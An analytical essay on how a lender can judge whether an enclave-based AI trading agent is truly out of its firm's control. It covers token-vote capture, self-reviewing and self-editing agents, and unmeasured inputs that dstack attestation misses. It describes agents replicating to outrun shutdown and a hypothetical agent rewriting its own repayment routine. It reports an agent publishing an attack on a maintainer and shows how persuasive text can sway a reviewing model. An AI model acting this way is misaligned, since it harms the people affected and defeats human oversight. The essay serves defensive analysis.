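Secret Network's rules are typical in outline, and Blockworks' *Secret Token Transparency Filing* gives the current figures. A proposal needs a deposit of 5,000 SCRT, the network's token, and the vote lasts seven days. Only tokens staked (locked up) with a validator count, and unlocking them takes 21 days. At least 33.4% of staked tokens must vote, and more than half of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be yes. Voters can also choose "No with Veto", which defeats the proposal if it reaches 33.4%. An expedited vote takes one day but needs a two-thirds majority and a larger deposit.

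The lender gets little notice beyond the vote itself. Valopers' *Secret Network v1.21 Upgrade* (2025) records a vote that closed at 13:09, with the upgrade planned for about 15:00 the same day. For version 1.26, Secret3 planned a gap of five minutes between the end of the vote and the upgrade. If the trading agent followed this practice, the lender would have to count the exit window from the start of the vote. A seven-day vote would leave it 2 days to spare, the same as a seven-day timelock, but a one-day vote would leave it four days short (1 − 2 − 3 = −4). There can be a good reason for a short vote. Secret Network used one in July 2025 to fix recently disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Valopers' *Secret Network v1.20 Upgrade (expedited)* (2025).

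### Who carries out the result

A vote binds the operator only if software acts on the result without the operator's help. In the five steps above, a contract does this. Secret Network depends on its validators instead, because its enclaves never receive the vote count. Validators normally follow the vote, but they install each release themselves and could refuse.

Since version 1.21.6, Secret Network has also let developers of individual applications deploy contracts whose code only a governance vote can replace. SCRT Labs moved its own standard token contracts to this arrangement.

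Many votes, called signaling votes, have no automatic effect and depend on people to carry out the result. Sometimes the people in charge don't hold a vote. In 2026, the rollup Scroll planned to give more control to an administrators' multisig. Someone replying to its *Governance Update* asked who the signers were, how many had to sign, whether any were independent of the Scroll Foundation, and why there was no on-chain vote.

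The best-known AI system that token holders steer is Botto, an art-making program launched in 2021 by the German artist Mario Klingemann and a group of developers. Each week it presents 350 of its images, and holders of the BOTTO token vote on them. The project auctions a winning image, and the votes help train the software that selects later images. Holders also vote on how the project should run. These votes are more like instructions to the developers, because Botto relies on them instead of an enclave to put changes into effect. A holder who votes for a new image model has to trust the developers to install it. Token holders therefore influence Botto's taste, but their votes don't prevent the developers from changing the program.

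### The price of a majority

Anyone who can buy tokens can buy votes. If N is the number of tokens, t the share of them that will vote against the attacker, and p the average price the attacker pays, then an attacker who buys from people who don't vote needs slightly more than tN tokens, at a cost of about

C = t × N × p

Suppose the trading agent's wallet contains $3 million. The firm has issued 100 million tokens, which trade at $0.05, and 20% of them vote. The attacker needs 100 million × 0.20 × $0.05 = $1 million to buy enough tokens to approve a version 2 that sends the $3 million to the attacker's own account. The attacker still has the tokens afterward, though they may be worth very little by then.

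Buying 20 million tokens would push the price up, probably by a lot. The attack is no longer profitable once the average purchase price reaches $0.15, three times the starting price. Stricter rules and higher turnout also help, as the table shows. These figures do not include whatever the attacker could get by reselling the tokens.

| Who votes against | Yes votes required | Tokens needed | Cost at $0.05 | Average price at which the attack stops paying |
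|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all tokens | Half | 20 million | $1.0 million | $0.15 |
| 20% of all tokens | Two thirds | 40 million | $2.0 million | $0.075 |
| Every token the attacker doesn't own | Half | 50 million | $2.5 million | $0.06 |
| Every token the attacker doesn't own | Two thirds | 67 million | $3.3 million | $0.045 |

Even full turnout doesn't make the agent safe under simple majority rule, because buying half of all tokens costs less than the wallet holds. A one-third veto works much like a two-thirds majority. If 20 million tokens vote to veto, the attacker needs about 40 million to outvote them.

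The firm may not need to buy anything. If it kept 30 million tokens when it issued them and the holders of 20 million others vote, it alone can win every vote decided by simple majority. The lender therefore has to find out how many tokens the firm, its staff and its investors own, which is difficult because one person can have any number of wallets.

### Turnout and concentration

Published turnout is often a share of staked tokens, which makes participation look higher than it is. The version 1.21 vote had 53.21% turnout and 99.97% yes votes, and the one-day vote had 43.86% turnout. A more contested vote in August 2025, on moving the community's treasury to the Secret Network Foundation, had 43.04% turnout, with 72.34% voting yes and 14.21% voting to veto, according to Valopers' *Move Community Pool Treasury to SNF* (2025). The turnout percentages are approximate because Valopers seems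 to divide all three totals by the same stake of about 144 million SCRT. The version 1.21 vote drew the most votes of the three, 76.6 million, which is about a fifth of the 362 million SCRT that existed in mid-2026 and close to the turnout in the invented example.

A forum member put the market value of all SCRT at about $12 million in summer 2026, or 3.3 cents per token. At that price, 76.6 million tokens would cost about $2.5 million, not counting any rise in the price. The buyer would also have to stake the tokens and then wait 21 days to unstake them.

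Large holders can move many votes at once, and the tokens they vote with may belong to other people. In August 2026 Solana, a much larger blockchain, voted to issue fewer new tokens, with 176.29 million SOL in favour, 66.19 million against and 20.63 million abstaining, according to The Defiant's *Solana Validators Approve Doubling Disinflation in First Governance Vote*. A few hours before the vote passed, the largest validator of Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, had switched about 8.1 million SOL from against to for. This was about 3% of all votes cast, and the yes side would have been well ahead without it. But a single company made the switch, and validators generally vote with tokens that other people have staked with them.

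### Beanstalk and Tornado Cash

An attacker may be able to borrow tokens instead of buying them. Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a coin meant to stay near one dollar. People who deposited money got votes, and an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after it was submitted. In April 2022 an attacker proposed sending themselves the project's funds. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. The attacker deposited the money, received more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the project and repaid the lenders. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million. Its developers halted it, raised new money and restarted it that August with a multisig in place of the on-chain vote.

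The one-day delay did not prevent the attack on Beanstalk because nobody acted on the proposal in time. A better rule would have counted only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared, since a flash loan cannot last from one block to the next. A lock-up period also prevents voting with flash loans, but it does not stop an attacker who borrows tokens for a month.

In May 2023 an attacker took over the governance of Tornado Cash by misleading its token holders. The token holders could no longer change the pool contracts, but they still controlled a vault of locked tokens and some other contracts. The attacker submitted a proposal described as a copy of one that had already passed, but it contained an extra function that let its author delete the proposal's code. After the vote, the attacker deleted the code, put different code at the same address and had the governance contract run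 it. The new code gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 legitimate ones.

The attacker withdrew about 483,000 TORN, the project's token, worth around $2 million at the time, and the token's price fell sharply. The attacker then submitted another proposal that returned control to the holders, and it passed within days. The money in the pools was never at risk because no vote could affect it.

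A vote on an enclave's measurement would have prevented the swap, because different code has a different hash, but it would not have helped voters who trusted the description without reading the code. Version 2 of the trading agent could be exactly the program the holders approved and still contain a line that pays the attacker.

### Secret Network without its developer

In 2026 Secret Network's voters had to decide what to do when SCRT Labs, the company that wrote the code, left. Earlier in the year, thieves had exploited the bridge that moved tokens between Secret Network and Axelar, another network, and taken about $4.67 million, according to one of the victims. In July SCRT Labs announced that it would move the SCRT token to Arbitrum, an Ethereum rollup, because it no longer thought the existing network could pay for itself. It would release the source code and stop supporting the network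 on 1 September however the vote went. SCRT Labs warned that the network's survival would then depend on third-party validators.

SCRT Labs put the move to a signaling vote, proposal 360. According to its *Signaling Proposal* (SCRT Labs, 2026), a yes vote "does not by itself move any funds". Holders risked losing tokens held in contracts unless they withdrew them first, and compensation for the theft would depend on a later plan.

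The Secret Network Foundation (2026), a separate body that supports the network, answered with proposal 361, also titled *Signaling Proposal*. The Foundation wanted to keep the network running and give 60% of the treasury to the victims and 40% to upkeep. It also asked holders for a mandate to "recover" tokens in wallets associated with SCRT Labs, arguing that Labs had received them to develop the network and was now abandoning the job. If Labs didn't agree, the Foundation would protect the decision "through other means", which it didn't specify.

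SCRT Labs voted No with Veto. It later wrote that it did not object to continuing the network and that it had vetoed an attempt to take property that did not belong to the Foundation. Voters rejected SCRT Labs' own proposal 360 the same month.

#### How many votes SCRT Labs had

On 28 July Lisa Loud, the Foundation's executive director, published a new draft, *Community Continuance of Secret Network (L1)* (Loud, 2026). She wrote that Labs and related holders might control "a majority or controlling share of voting power", and that they might have hidden some of it by moving tokens through sSCRT, a version of SCRT with private balances. She also wrote that Labs had blocked proposals before. SCRT Labs replied in the same thread that there was no hidden majority, that its total interest in SCRT was below 10%, and that most of its wallets were publicly known and labelled.

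Both sides could be partly right, because a stake much smaller than a majority can block a proposal. Labs's "below 10%" could refer to the whole supply, which would allow it up to about 36 million SCRT. If Labs had staked that many and others cast 62 million votes, the total in the contested treasury vote of 2025, Labs would have about 37% of the votes cast, enough to veto anything. But if it meant 10% of staked tokens, at most about 14 million, Labs could never veto alone, because a valid vote needs at least 48 million tokens and 14 million is only about 30% of that. Labs didn't say which it meant. A company that runs a validator can also vote with tokens that others have staked with it, unless those holders vote themselves.

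The arithmetic doesn't show that Labs had a hidden stake, and Loud gave no figures for one. In her July draft, she promised that the final version would include an estimate of Labs' voting power. The section on concentrated voting power in the later draft, *Secret^3*, mentions only "large historical holders".

The two sides also argued over accounts and equipment. According to SCRT Labs, Foundation staff who had permission to post from the network's X account changed its password and recovery email, and X later restored the account to the person who had created it in 2015. Labs says Loud described this as Labs locking the Foundation out. A token vote could not have settled the dispute, because X decides who gets an account back.

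#### Seven signers of sixteen

In both her drafts, Loud wrote that "chain- and upgrade-relevant signers" had to agree in addition to a vote, about 7 of roughly 16, with the exact threshold still to be confirmed. She didn't explain what they sign. The figure matches neither the ordinary upgrade route nor the emergency list, which required 11 of 25 validators. The emergency list may have changed, because *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25* includes an updated version. If the 16 signers are the list's new members, seven of them could approve new enclave code without a vote. If they control something else, such as a treasury, the consequences for the enclaves' secrets are much smaller.

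#### The August vote

The final plan kept the network going by creating new tokens. Existing holders would keep their 362 million SCRT, but the network would issue another 1,079 million, reducing their share of the total to about 25%. The new tokens would go to the Foundation, a new core development team, validators, builders and the victims of the theft, among others. One victim calculated that the 44 million SCRT set aside for victims was worth about $366,000, less than 8% of the loss. Loud agreed that this was partial compensation but said the victims would otherwise get nothing.

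SCRT Labs announced that it would "sit those decisions out". Voting on version 1.26 was due to run from 11 to 18 August, and proposal 365 passed on 19 August, according to Blockworks. The upgrade created the tokens and fixed inflation at 5% a year. The result doesn't show whether SCRT Labs could have blocked the plan, because it stayed out of the vote.

The vote also affects who will win later votes. Owners can vote with new tokens as soon as they stake them, even if they can't sell them for years, and the Foundation said it would stake the allocations it manages. The draft's unlocking schedule implies about 299 million SCRT each for the Foundation and for core development, which is funded through the Foundation. If the final allocations were similar and the Foundation votes with both, it has at least 41% of all possible votes, enough to veto any proposal even if all other holders vote. If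 only the holders of the 144 million SCRT staked earlier vote against it, it has about 80% of the votes cast.

This affects the enclaves' secrets as well as budgets, because a validator's power to approve new enclave code depends on how much SCRT people have staked with it. The Foundation plans to spread its stake among many validators. They could refuse to sign a malicious upgrade, but the Foundation can presumably move its stake away from any that refuse. Loud had warned that Labs might have too many votes, and the plan that passed seems to have given the Foundation more votes than Labs is known to have had.

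#### The enclave signing key

SCRT Labs has not announced giving its enclave signing key to anyone, so it presumably still has the key. The key is no longer needed to upgrade the network, since *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.24.1* lists the planned removal of the signature requirement among that release's changes. The key matters only for any files that survive from before the migration.

Labs also still controls the repository that contains the network's code, according to Blockworks. This control is much weaker, because anyone can copy open-source code and continue developing it elsewhere.

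### Independence from the firm, and from whom else

Secret Network's experience is evidence for token voting. Its main developer left on a date it had chosen, and about two weeks earlier the token holders had approved a plan to carry on without it. A trading agent with a working voting contract could survive the firm's bankruptcy in the same way, if someone were willing to write the next version.

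The lender may not be any safer, because token holders have different interests from creditors. Holders could vote for a version 2 that pays them the whole wallet and leaves the loan unpaid. This would require no hacking, and every step would be on the public record. In Proposal 361, a milder case, voters considered whether to take assets that someone else claimed to own. Company law limits what shareholders can take while the company owes money, but a voting contract has only the limits its authors wrote into it.

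A token vote gives the operator's control over updates to whoever can assemble enough tokens. That may be thousands of independent people, the firm and two investors, or a thief who used a loan to get tokens, and the group can change overnight while the agent's code stays the same. The firm can honestly claim that it cannot change the agent alone if software enforces the vote, there is no other way to update the agent, and the firm and its allies have too few tokens to win.

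To reduce its risk, the lender can ask for a separate veto over any update while its loan is outstanding. The firm could also limit how much money the agent holds. At a token price of $0.05 and 20% turnout, if the agent held no more than $1 million, the votes needed to steal the money would cost at least as much as the thief could take. But the limit has to fall when the token price falls, and a token can lose half its value in a day.

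## Updates that the agent approves or writes itself

Under a token vote, whoever gathers enough tokens can change the agent. The firm could instead let the agent decide on its own updates. Outsiders might propose new code for the agent to accept or refuse, or the agent might rewrite its own code, its memory or the prompts that guide its language model.

Updates that the agent approves or writes itself are attractive because no human has to authorise anything. *From wallet to company*, by EigenCloud, a platform that runs agents in enclaves, describes an agent that spends its money without a human signature or a founder approving invoices. But that example concerns spending, not who can replace the agent's code.

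### An agent that reviews proposals

The firm could build a reviewing agent by altering the handover routine in version 1. Instead of checking signatures from the firm and the lender, version 1 would do the following:

1. It receives the source code of version 2 and an explanation of the changes.
2. It compiles the source inside the enclave, so that it knows which measurement belongs to the code under review.
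3. It runs version 2 on recorded market data, without giving it the wallet key.
4. It gives its language model the source, the test results and a fixed set of written rules, and asks for a yes or a no.
5. After a yes, it confirms version 2's measurement by local attestation and hands over the key.

Ordinary code could replace the model in step 4, but it can establish very little about another program. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. According to *Darwin Godel Machine*, a paper about a practical relative of that design, such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the practical version relies on tests. A version 2 that trades honestly on recorded data but empties the wallet next March would pass any such test, though a model that reads the code might notice that it will empty the wallet.

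This design shares a weakness with the frozen agent. If version 1 crashes at startup, it can't review its own repair.

EigenCloud's *AgentKit*, a toolkit for building agents, has a modest form of agent approval. Each agent has a file for its personality, a file for its actions and schedule, and a constitution that lists what it must always or never do. The agent can rewrite its personality and schedule as it runs. The constitution changes only if the creator proposes a change and the agent consents. However, the text of EigenCloud's sample constitution calls it "the only immutable document".

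The agent's consent restrains the creator only if the creator can't replace the program that requires it. EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era* says developers can define who may upgrade an agent and under what circumstances. A lender would have to check that setting before relying on the agent's consent.

### An agent that rewrites itself

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes the self-editing design as the last of four levels. At level 1, a human sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by closing an account. At level 2, the agent earns at least as much as it costs to run. At level 3, it rents new machines and copies itself to them, including its keys, faster than anyone can shut the copies down. At level 4, it also changes its own code. It monitors its results, proposes and tests a change, deploys it, and reverses it if the results get worse.

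The researchers call the outcome "launch-and-detach" because the developer stops directing the agent after releasing it. They consider this a near-term possibility and want people to prepare for it. They acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and that agents that modify themselves can lose abilities.

Outsiders may not be able to see a change that an agent makes to itself inside an enclave. If the agent builds a new image, the image has a new measurement and needs a handover to get the wallet key. If the agent edits files that the running program reads, the measurement stays the same and doesn't reveal the change.

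Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source code for an agent that edits itself while running. When first started, the agent creates an Ethereum wallet and follows a "genesis prompt" from its creator. It can then rewrite its source code, install tools and change its schedule. Conway Research limits how often the agent can make changes, protects a short constitution from editing, and logs every change for the creator to inspect. But the documentation describes ordinary Linux machines and mentions no enclave or attestation, so whoever controls the machine can presumably read the wallet key and rewrite everything, including the constitution.

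Sovra, an AI cartoonist that EigenCloud launched in February 2026, runs in an enclave. In EigenCloud's launch post, *Sovra* (2026), the agent's builder calls earlier agents puppets because their owners could always change the prompts. But according to the project's technical guide, also titled *Sovra*, the developer installs new versions with a single command, and the files that define Sovra's persona are part of the code. According to the launch post, upgrades would be public, but a delay before upgrades and giving up ownership would come later. By the post's definition, Sovra was still a puppet at launch, although outsiders could follow its changes.

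EigenCloud also advertises that Sovra "improves itself with the help of human and AI contributors". Today the code only lets Sovra revise a stored "worldview" of beliefs and themes as it works. The plan for larger changes is a form of futarchy, or government by prediction market. Anyone could propose new code, and traders would bet on whether accepting it would raise a measure such as revenue by, for example, 25%. If enough of the money were on yes, Sovra would adopt the code. Traders who bet wrongly would pay those who bet correctly. Updates would no longer need the developer's signature, but the traders would approve them rather than the agent. Someone who wanted a harmful version could buy enough yes bets to get it adopted, and would profit if they stole more than they lost on the bets.

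Self-editing has worked best where success is easy to measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, from 20.0% to 50.0% by changing its own code. The system archives earlier variants and can start again from any of them. A trading agent can also restore its old code, but doing so won't recover money lost through a bad edit.

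### Whether it helps that no human signs

There is a reasonable case that such an agent is independent. The firm chose the update rule before launch, the rule is in the measured code, and from then on nobody's signature releases the wallet key. A thief therefore can't get the wallet key by stealing the firm's signing keys, and a court can't force an update by ordering the firm to sign one.

However, the firm wrote the rule, and it may have trained the model that applies it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* assumes throughout that the developer sets the agent's main goal and that the agent never rewrites it. The developer may also keep some control over the agent's money. The researchers describe agents that share a wallet with their developer, who could stop them by withdrawing the funds, and agents that pay part of their surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect these arrangements to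 appear before fully independent agents because developers profit from them.

Every frozen program reflects its developer's past decisions. This is less of a problem for code and written rules, because the lender can read them before lending. But nobody can read a model's weights and list the proposals it would accept. A firm that trained its own reviewer could have taught it to approve proposals with some inconspicuous feature. The firm could instead choose a widely used model from an unconnected company, but that company would then influence every update.

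The firm can also get what it wants without giving orders, by choosing which updates to propose. Suppose the exchange changes its price format and the agent starts losing money every hour. The firm offers a version 2 that fixes the problem and also pays the firm a fee on each trade. The agent can accept both changes or keep losing money.

Letting anyone submit proposals through a public contract would help, because a rival programmer could offer the fix without the fee. If the contract numbered the proposals, the agent would notice a missing one. The firm still controls the agent's network connection and can hold messages back, so the agent could refuse to decide until it had seen every numbered proposal up to a recent block. The firm could then delay the agent's decision, but it couldn't make its own proposal look like the only one.

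### Persuasion as an update path

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is judging as text. A proposal can therefore contain arguments aimed at the reviewer as well as code, and if they succeed, the reviewer hands over the key. People can be misled too, as Tornado Cash's token holders were when they approved a proposal with a false description. But an attacker can't test a proposal on the real voters beforehand, whereas the firm knows the agent's published code and, if it can get access to the same model, can test arguments on a private copy until one works.

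Even without rehearsal, the firm can keep trying. If the model wrongly accepts a harmful proposal 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in N attempts is

1 − 0.99^N

The chance is 63% for 100 attempts. The agent could count its refusals and stop considering proposals, but the host might erase the count by restoring an older copy of the agent's storage. A public contract that accepted one proposal a month would allow only 12 attempts a year, which would lower the chance to 11%, but it would not prevent private rehearsal.

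Conway Research instructs its agents, in their constitution, to guard their reasoning and prompts against manipulation and not to treat obedience to strangers as a virtue. This is sensible advice, but it is more text to be interpreted by the same model that an attacker is trying to persuade. If an update had to pass the fixed tests and also be approved by several models from different companies, an attacker would have a harder time finding an argument that worked.

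A self-editing agent is more exposed, because nobody has to submit a proposal. Any web page, message or market report that the agent reads could influence what it writes into its own files.

The firm can truthfully say that it can't change an agent that reviews its own updates unless the agent's model approves the change. The lender can't tell from a measurement how hard that approval is to get.

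### What a verifier loses

The measurement doesn't cover anything the agent has added to its memory or prompts since it started. In EigenCloud's *Architecture*, for example, the attestation identifies the software package that has access to an agent's key. EigenCloud's *Why does verifiable compute matter?* defines an agent's identity more broadly, as "code + data + upgrades + state". Grigor and colleagues similarly note that proofs of correct computation cover a single run of a fixed program, whereas an agent takes many steps and changes as it goes.

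An incident in February 2026 shows how much this can matter. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw, offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the code, and the agent published a long blog post attacking him. His account, in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduces the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and ended with an invitation for the agent to update it, as OpenClaw's standard version does.

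The agent's anonymous operator said they had given it very little guidance and didn't know when that instruction was added to the file. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He couldn't determine whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines. Attesting the OpenClaw program wouldn't have settled this, because the program's hash would have been the same whoever edited the file.

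### A signed record of the agent's changes

A signed record of changes could restore much of what the verifier loses, if the agent can't edit the program that keeps it. Before any change takes effect, this program would add a numbered entry to a hash chain, recording the change and whether it came from the agent or an outsider's proposal. It would sign the entry with a key that never leaves the enclave and post the entry's hash on a blockchain. To check the agent, the lender would start with the files in the attested image, apply every change in order, hash the result, and compare it with the hash of the current files in a fresh quote.

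The lender would then know which code and prompts the agent is using and when each line appeared. In MJ Rathbun's case, such a record would have separated the lines the operator typed from those the agent wrote. It would not show who gave the agent an idea, because an operator could plant a suggestion on a web page that the agent was likely to read. The lender would also have to read all the changes. If the firm did not want to publish its trading methods, it could post only the hashes and show the lender the full text in private.

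When an agent reviews updates, the record should include every question to the model and every answer, including refusals. Grigor and colleagues tested a way to prove what an outside model replied, using a notarised transcript of the encrypted connection. Requests made this way typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. But a host could ask twenty times and present only the answer it liked, so the record would also have to number the questions.

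Existing records fall short of this. Automaton keeps its log in a folder on the agent's own machine, where whoever controls the machine could presumably alter it. *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026) describes ERC-8181, an Ethereum standard under which an agent posts hashes of its saved states to a public test network. A hash shows that the state changed, but not how. The agent also names a recovery party in advance, so a lender would need to know who that is and what they can take over.

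### The trading agent under its own control

With a reviewing agent, anyone who can submit a proposal to the model can start a change. The model can refuse it, and the firm can switch the machine off, but the lender has no say. The lender also gets no notice, since the model may approve the change within seconds. The firm could give the lender notice by having version 1 announce its approval at once and then wait seven days before the change takes effect. This would leave the lender the same 2 days to spare as a seven-day timelock. Version 2's new measurement would show that the code had changed.

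A self-editing agent can start a change at any moment, and nobody can stop it except by switching off the machine. Without a delay, the lender's exit window for every edit is 0 − 2 − 3 = −5 days. Only a signed record would show that an edit had happened.

The self-editing agent may be independent of the firm and still be bad for the lender. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent that seeks steady revenue could drift into illegal work because it pays better. A trading agent might similarly discover that its balance grows faster when it postpones repayments, and rewrite its repayment routine to do so. The firm could truthfully say that it had nothing to do with the change. Before lending, the lender should insist that the agent can't edit the repayment routine, or that any edit takes effect only after the lender has had enough time to get its money back.

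## Changes that leave the attested hash untouched

A firm can give up every update path described so far and still change what its agent does. The hash covers the agent's program but not the settings, downloads and stored notes that the program reads. These are called unmeasured inputs, and any of them can change the agent's behaviour as much as new code would. The language model that many agents call over the internet is also an unmeasured input, and the company that runs it can replace it at any time.

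dstack is the best case to study because its documentation is detailed and zkSecurity published its audit in full.

### What a dstack quote covers

On Intel TDX, the measurement consists of several values. In dstack, four cover the firmware, virtual hardware, kernel and the rest of the operating system, and a fifth, RTMR3, covers the application. RTMR3 is a hash chain that software can add entries to but can't reset while the machine is running. A verifier gets the list of entries along with the quote, recomputes the chain and checks that the result matches the RTMR3 value in the quote.

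Before the agent receives any keys, dstack adds the compose hash to RTMR3. This is the hash of the agent's configuration file, `app-compose.json`. According to Phala, the file includes the list of containers, the script that runs before they start, and the names of the settings that the operator may supply. The machine reads this file and four others from the host when it starts. zkSecurity found that only two of the five were measured.

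| Item | Covered by the quote? | Who can change it without changing the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, operating system | Yes | Nobody |
| `app-compose.json` | Yes | Nobody |
| Container image named by its hash | Yes | Nobody |
| Container image named by a tag | Only the tag | Anyone who can publish to the image registry |
| Values of secret settings | No | The operator, or anyone with access to the host |
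| `.sys-config.json` (addresses of the key manager and other services) | No | The host |
| `.user-config` (extra settings for the application) | No | The operator or the host |
| Anything the agent downloads while running | No | Whoever controls the source |

Phala responded to the finding about the configuration files by documenting why it considers measuring the others unnecessary. Its reasoning is plausible for the key manager's address, because dstack separately records the key manager's identity in RTMR3, so a host that sent the agent to an impostor would change the quote. It is less convincing for `.user-config`, which the application can read and use however its developer likes.

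Phala repaired the flaws that could have let the host into the virtual machine, and its *Security Audit* lists several of these as fixed. For the unmeasured inputs, it mostly added warnings and instructions. A lender therefore can't assume that a recent version of dstack prevents changes through these inputs, and has to check whether the firm followed the instructions.

### Container images named by a tag

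A container image is a packaged program that the machine downloads from a registry when it starts. The configuration file can name an image by its digest, a hash of its contents, or by a tag such as "latest", a label that the image's publisher can move to a different program.

If the trading agent's file uses a tag, the firm can upload a new program under the same tag and restart the machine. The machine downloads the new program, the compose hash stays the same, and the key manager releases the wallet key. zkSecurity recommended that dstack either measure the digests or refuse any image without one. Phala agreed to make digests mandatory for production in its documentation and official examples.

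Pinning images by digest seems to have been applied unevenly. Phala's *Complete Chain of Trust*, a checklist for verifiers, requires digests and admits that the compose hash would be meaningless without them. But the sample deployment on dstack's project page still names its image by the tag "latest", a few lines below the promise that operators "can't swap code". Phala also says nobody can sneak a new image under an approved hash, because editing the tag in the file changes the hash. But an operator who controls the image repository can point the same tag at a new image without editing the file.

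The lender can check in a minute whether the file pins every image by digest. Lit Protocol's configuration file pins its images this way.

### Secret settings

An agent needs passwords that can't appear in a public file, and Phala's *Encrypted Secrets* describes how the operator supplies them. The configuration file refers to each setting by name. The operator encrypts the values on its own computer, and only the enclave can decrypt them. To change one value, the operator sends a complete new set and the machine restarts. The file hasn't changed, so no new hash needs approval and the change isn't recorded on the blockchain.

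This does little harm if the setting is a password for a market-data service. But Phala lets operators use the settings elsewhere in the file, including in the command that starts a container. If the trading agent's start command consisted of a setting called `START_COMMAND`, the firm could choose what the container runs at each restart. The same might work on the line that names the image, which would let the firm replace the whole program.

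The names are public, so the lender should read them. zkSecurity warns about names such as `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load extra code into programs as they start, and `PATH`, which determines where the system looks for programs. dstack loads the settings before it runs its own startup script, so a developer who allowed these names could interfere with that script. Phala's standard pre-launch script also accepts a root password and login keys as settings. The production operating system has no SSH server, which limits what the firm could do with the password and keys, but a container could include one.

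Like the operator, someone with access to the host can replace the settings, because anyone can get the public key that encrypts them. This attacker can't read the original values, so they would have to supply working replacements for any that the agent needs. Phala responded to this finding with a security guide and a plan to authenticate the settings. Authentication would stop this attack, but it wouldn't protect the lender from the firm, which would still be authorised to change the settings.

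During a rollback to an old version, Phala keeps the current settings so that an old password doesn't return. The approved version that a lender checked in March can therefore behave differently when it runs again in June.

Other platforms separate public and secret settings differently. According to EigenCloud's *Configure environment variables*, values supplied when the container launches are public and included in the attested measurement, while secrets go in a separate encrypted file. Google Cloud's *Launch policies* describes a list of settings that the party running the program may override, similar to dstack's list of names. All three platforms hide some values from the lender, as they must if the agent is to have passwords, but it matters whether the firm has put anything else among those values.

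A developer can narrow the gap in the agent's own code. The code could accept only certain values for a setting. It could also hash the non-secret settings and add the hash to RTMR3, which dstack lets applications do, so that the next quote would reveal any change to them.

### Prompts and plug-ins fetched while running

Some agents download their instructions so the operator can change them without a new release. If the trading agent fetches its prompt from the firm's website, the agent's hash covers the web address but not the text at that address. The firm can change the text at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the website or takes over its domain name.

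Plug-ins are more dangerous because they are code. In dstack, a program requests the application's keys through the local socket file `/var/run/dstack.sock`. A plug-in running in the same container as the agent can presumably use that socket too, so it could request the wallet key and send it out of the enclave. The lender would still receive a genuine quote with the expected hash.

Programs that nobody thinks of as plug-ins can also arrive this way. When Phala's standard script finds login details for Amazon's image registry, it installs Amazon's command-line tool inside the virtual machine. The compose hash covers the script, but it doesn't determine which program the machine installs unless the script checks a hash of the download.

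*Complete Chain of Trust* doesn't address these changes. It claims that "Nothing runs in the CVM that isn't measured or verified" (a CVM is a confidential virtual machine). Its short proof assumes that an attacker must tamper with one of seven things, such as the firmware, the images or the certificates, and shows that a check would catch tampering with any of them. The seven don't include the values of secret settings or the content that a program downloads, so the conclusion doesn't follow for an agent that uses either.

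The developer can close this route by writing the digest of each prompt or plug-in into the agent's code, so that the agent rejects any other. Changing either would then require a new image and a new approval. Checking for the firm's signature instead would be weaker, because it would keep out intruders but still let the firm update the agent by signing a new prompt or plug-in.

### An editable memory store

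Most agents keep notes between sessions on past trades, promises to counterparties and lessons from mistakes. The language model reads these notes before it acts, so anyone who can edit them can influence what it does. If the firm could add the line "the lender has agreed to extend the loan until December", the agent might well stop repaying.

Who can write to the notes depends on where they are stored. On dstack's encrypted disk, the host can't read or alter them, because the key manager releases the disk key only to approved code. The host can still put back an older copy of the disk, so the agent might forget that it had promised a repayment. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* suggests that developers add a counter that rises with every important change, so the agent can recognise an old copy. The counter is optional, and it works only if the agent keeps the last known value somewhere the host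 can't reset.

Many developers find it easier to keep the agent's memory in an ordinary database outside the enclave. EigenCloud's sample settings, for example, include a database address. Whoever administers that database can edit the agent's memory, and whoever controls the setting can connect the agent to a different database. Signing each entry with a key from inside the enclave would let the agent detect invented entries, and numbering the entries would let it detect gaps.

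An agent can also edit its own notes, and the signed record of changes that has been proposed for self-editing agents would cover those edits. But the firm doesn't need access to the storage if it can persuade the agent to write a note.

### The list of approved operating systems

The remaining routes are in the layers that control who gets the agent's keys. The first is the list of approved operating-system images in the DstackKms contract, which Phala runs for its cloud customers.

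A new operating system changes the quote but not the compose hash, so a lender that compares only the compose hash will miss it. Phala's quick verification checks only the nonce, the compose hash and Intel's signature, and labels the result "Trust Phala". Checking everything is better, but it still covers only the machine that answered. Suppose Phala approved an image with a backdoor and started a second copy of the trading agent on it. If the agent's contract permitted that machine, the key manager would release the wallet key to it, because the image and the compose hash would both be approved. The lender's quotes would still come from the first machine. The image's approval would appear on the blockchain, so a lender that watched for new approvals would have some warning.

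An approved image can be a risk without being malicious. zkSecurity found weaknesses in the Phala images it reviewed. Phala had built the firmware in a configuration that assumes a trustworthy host, which the auditors rated as a high-severity problem. The production system also included the QEMU guest agent, a remote-control program that could let a host read files and run commands. The auditors found no way to start it without changing the measurements, but they called what prevented this "brittle". Phala corrected both problems. However, its older images remain usable as long as they stay on the list, and an attacker would prefer those to the new ones.

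Removing them may be slow. Phala says that if a timelock owns the contract, even an emergency removal has to wait out the full delay.

### Upgrades of the key manager

Phala can also register a new version of the key manager in DstackKms, and nodes running that version then receive the root key behind every application's wallet.

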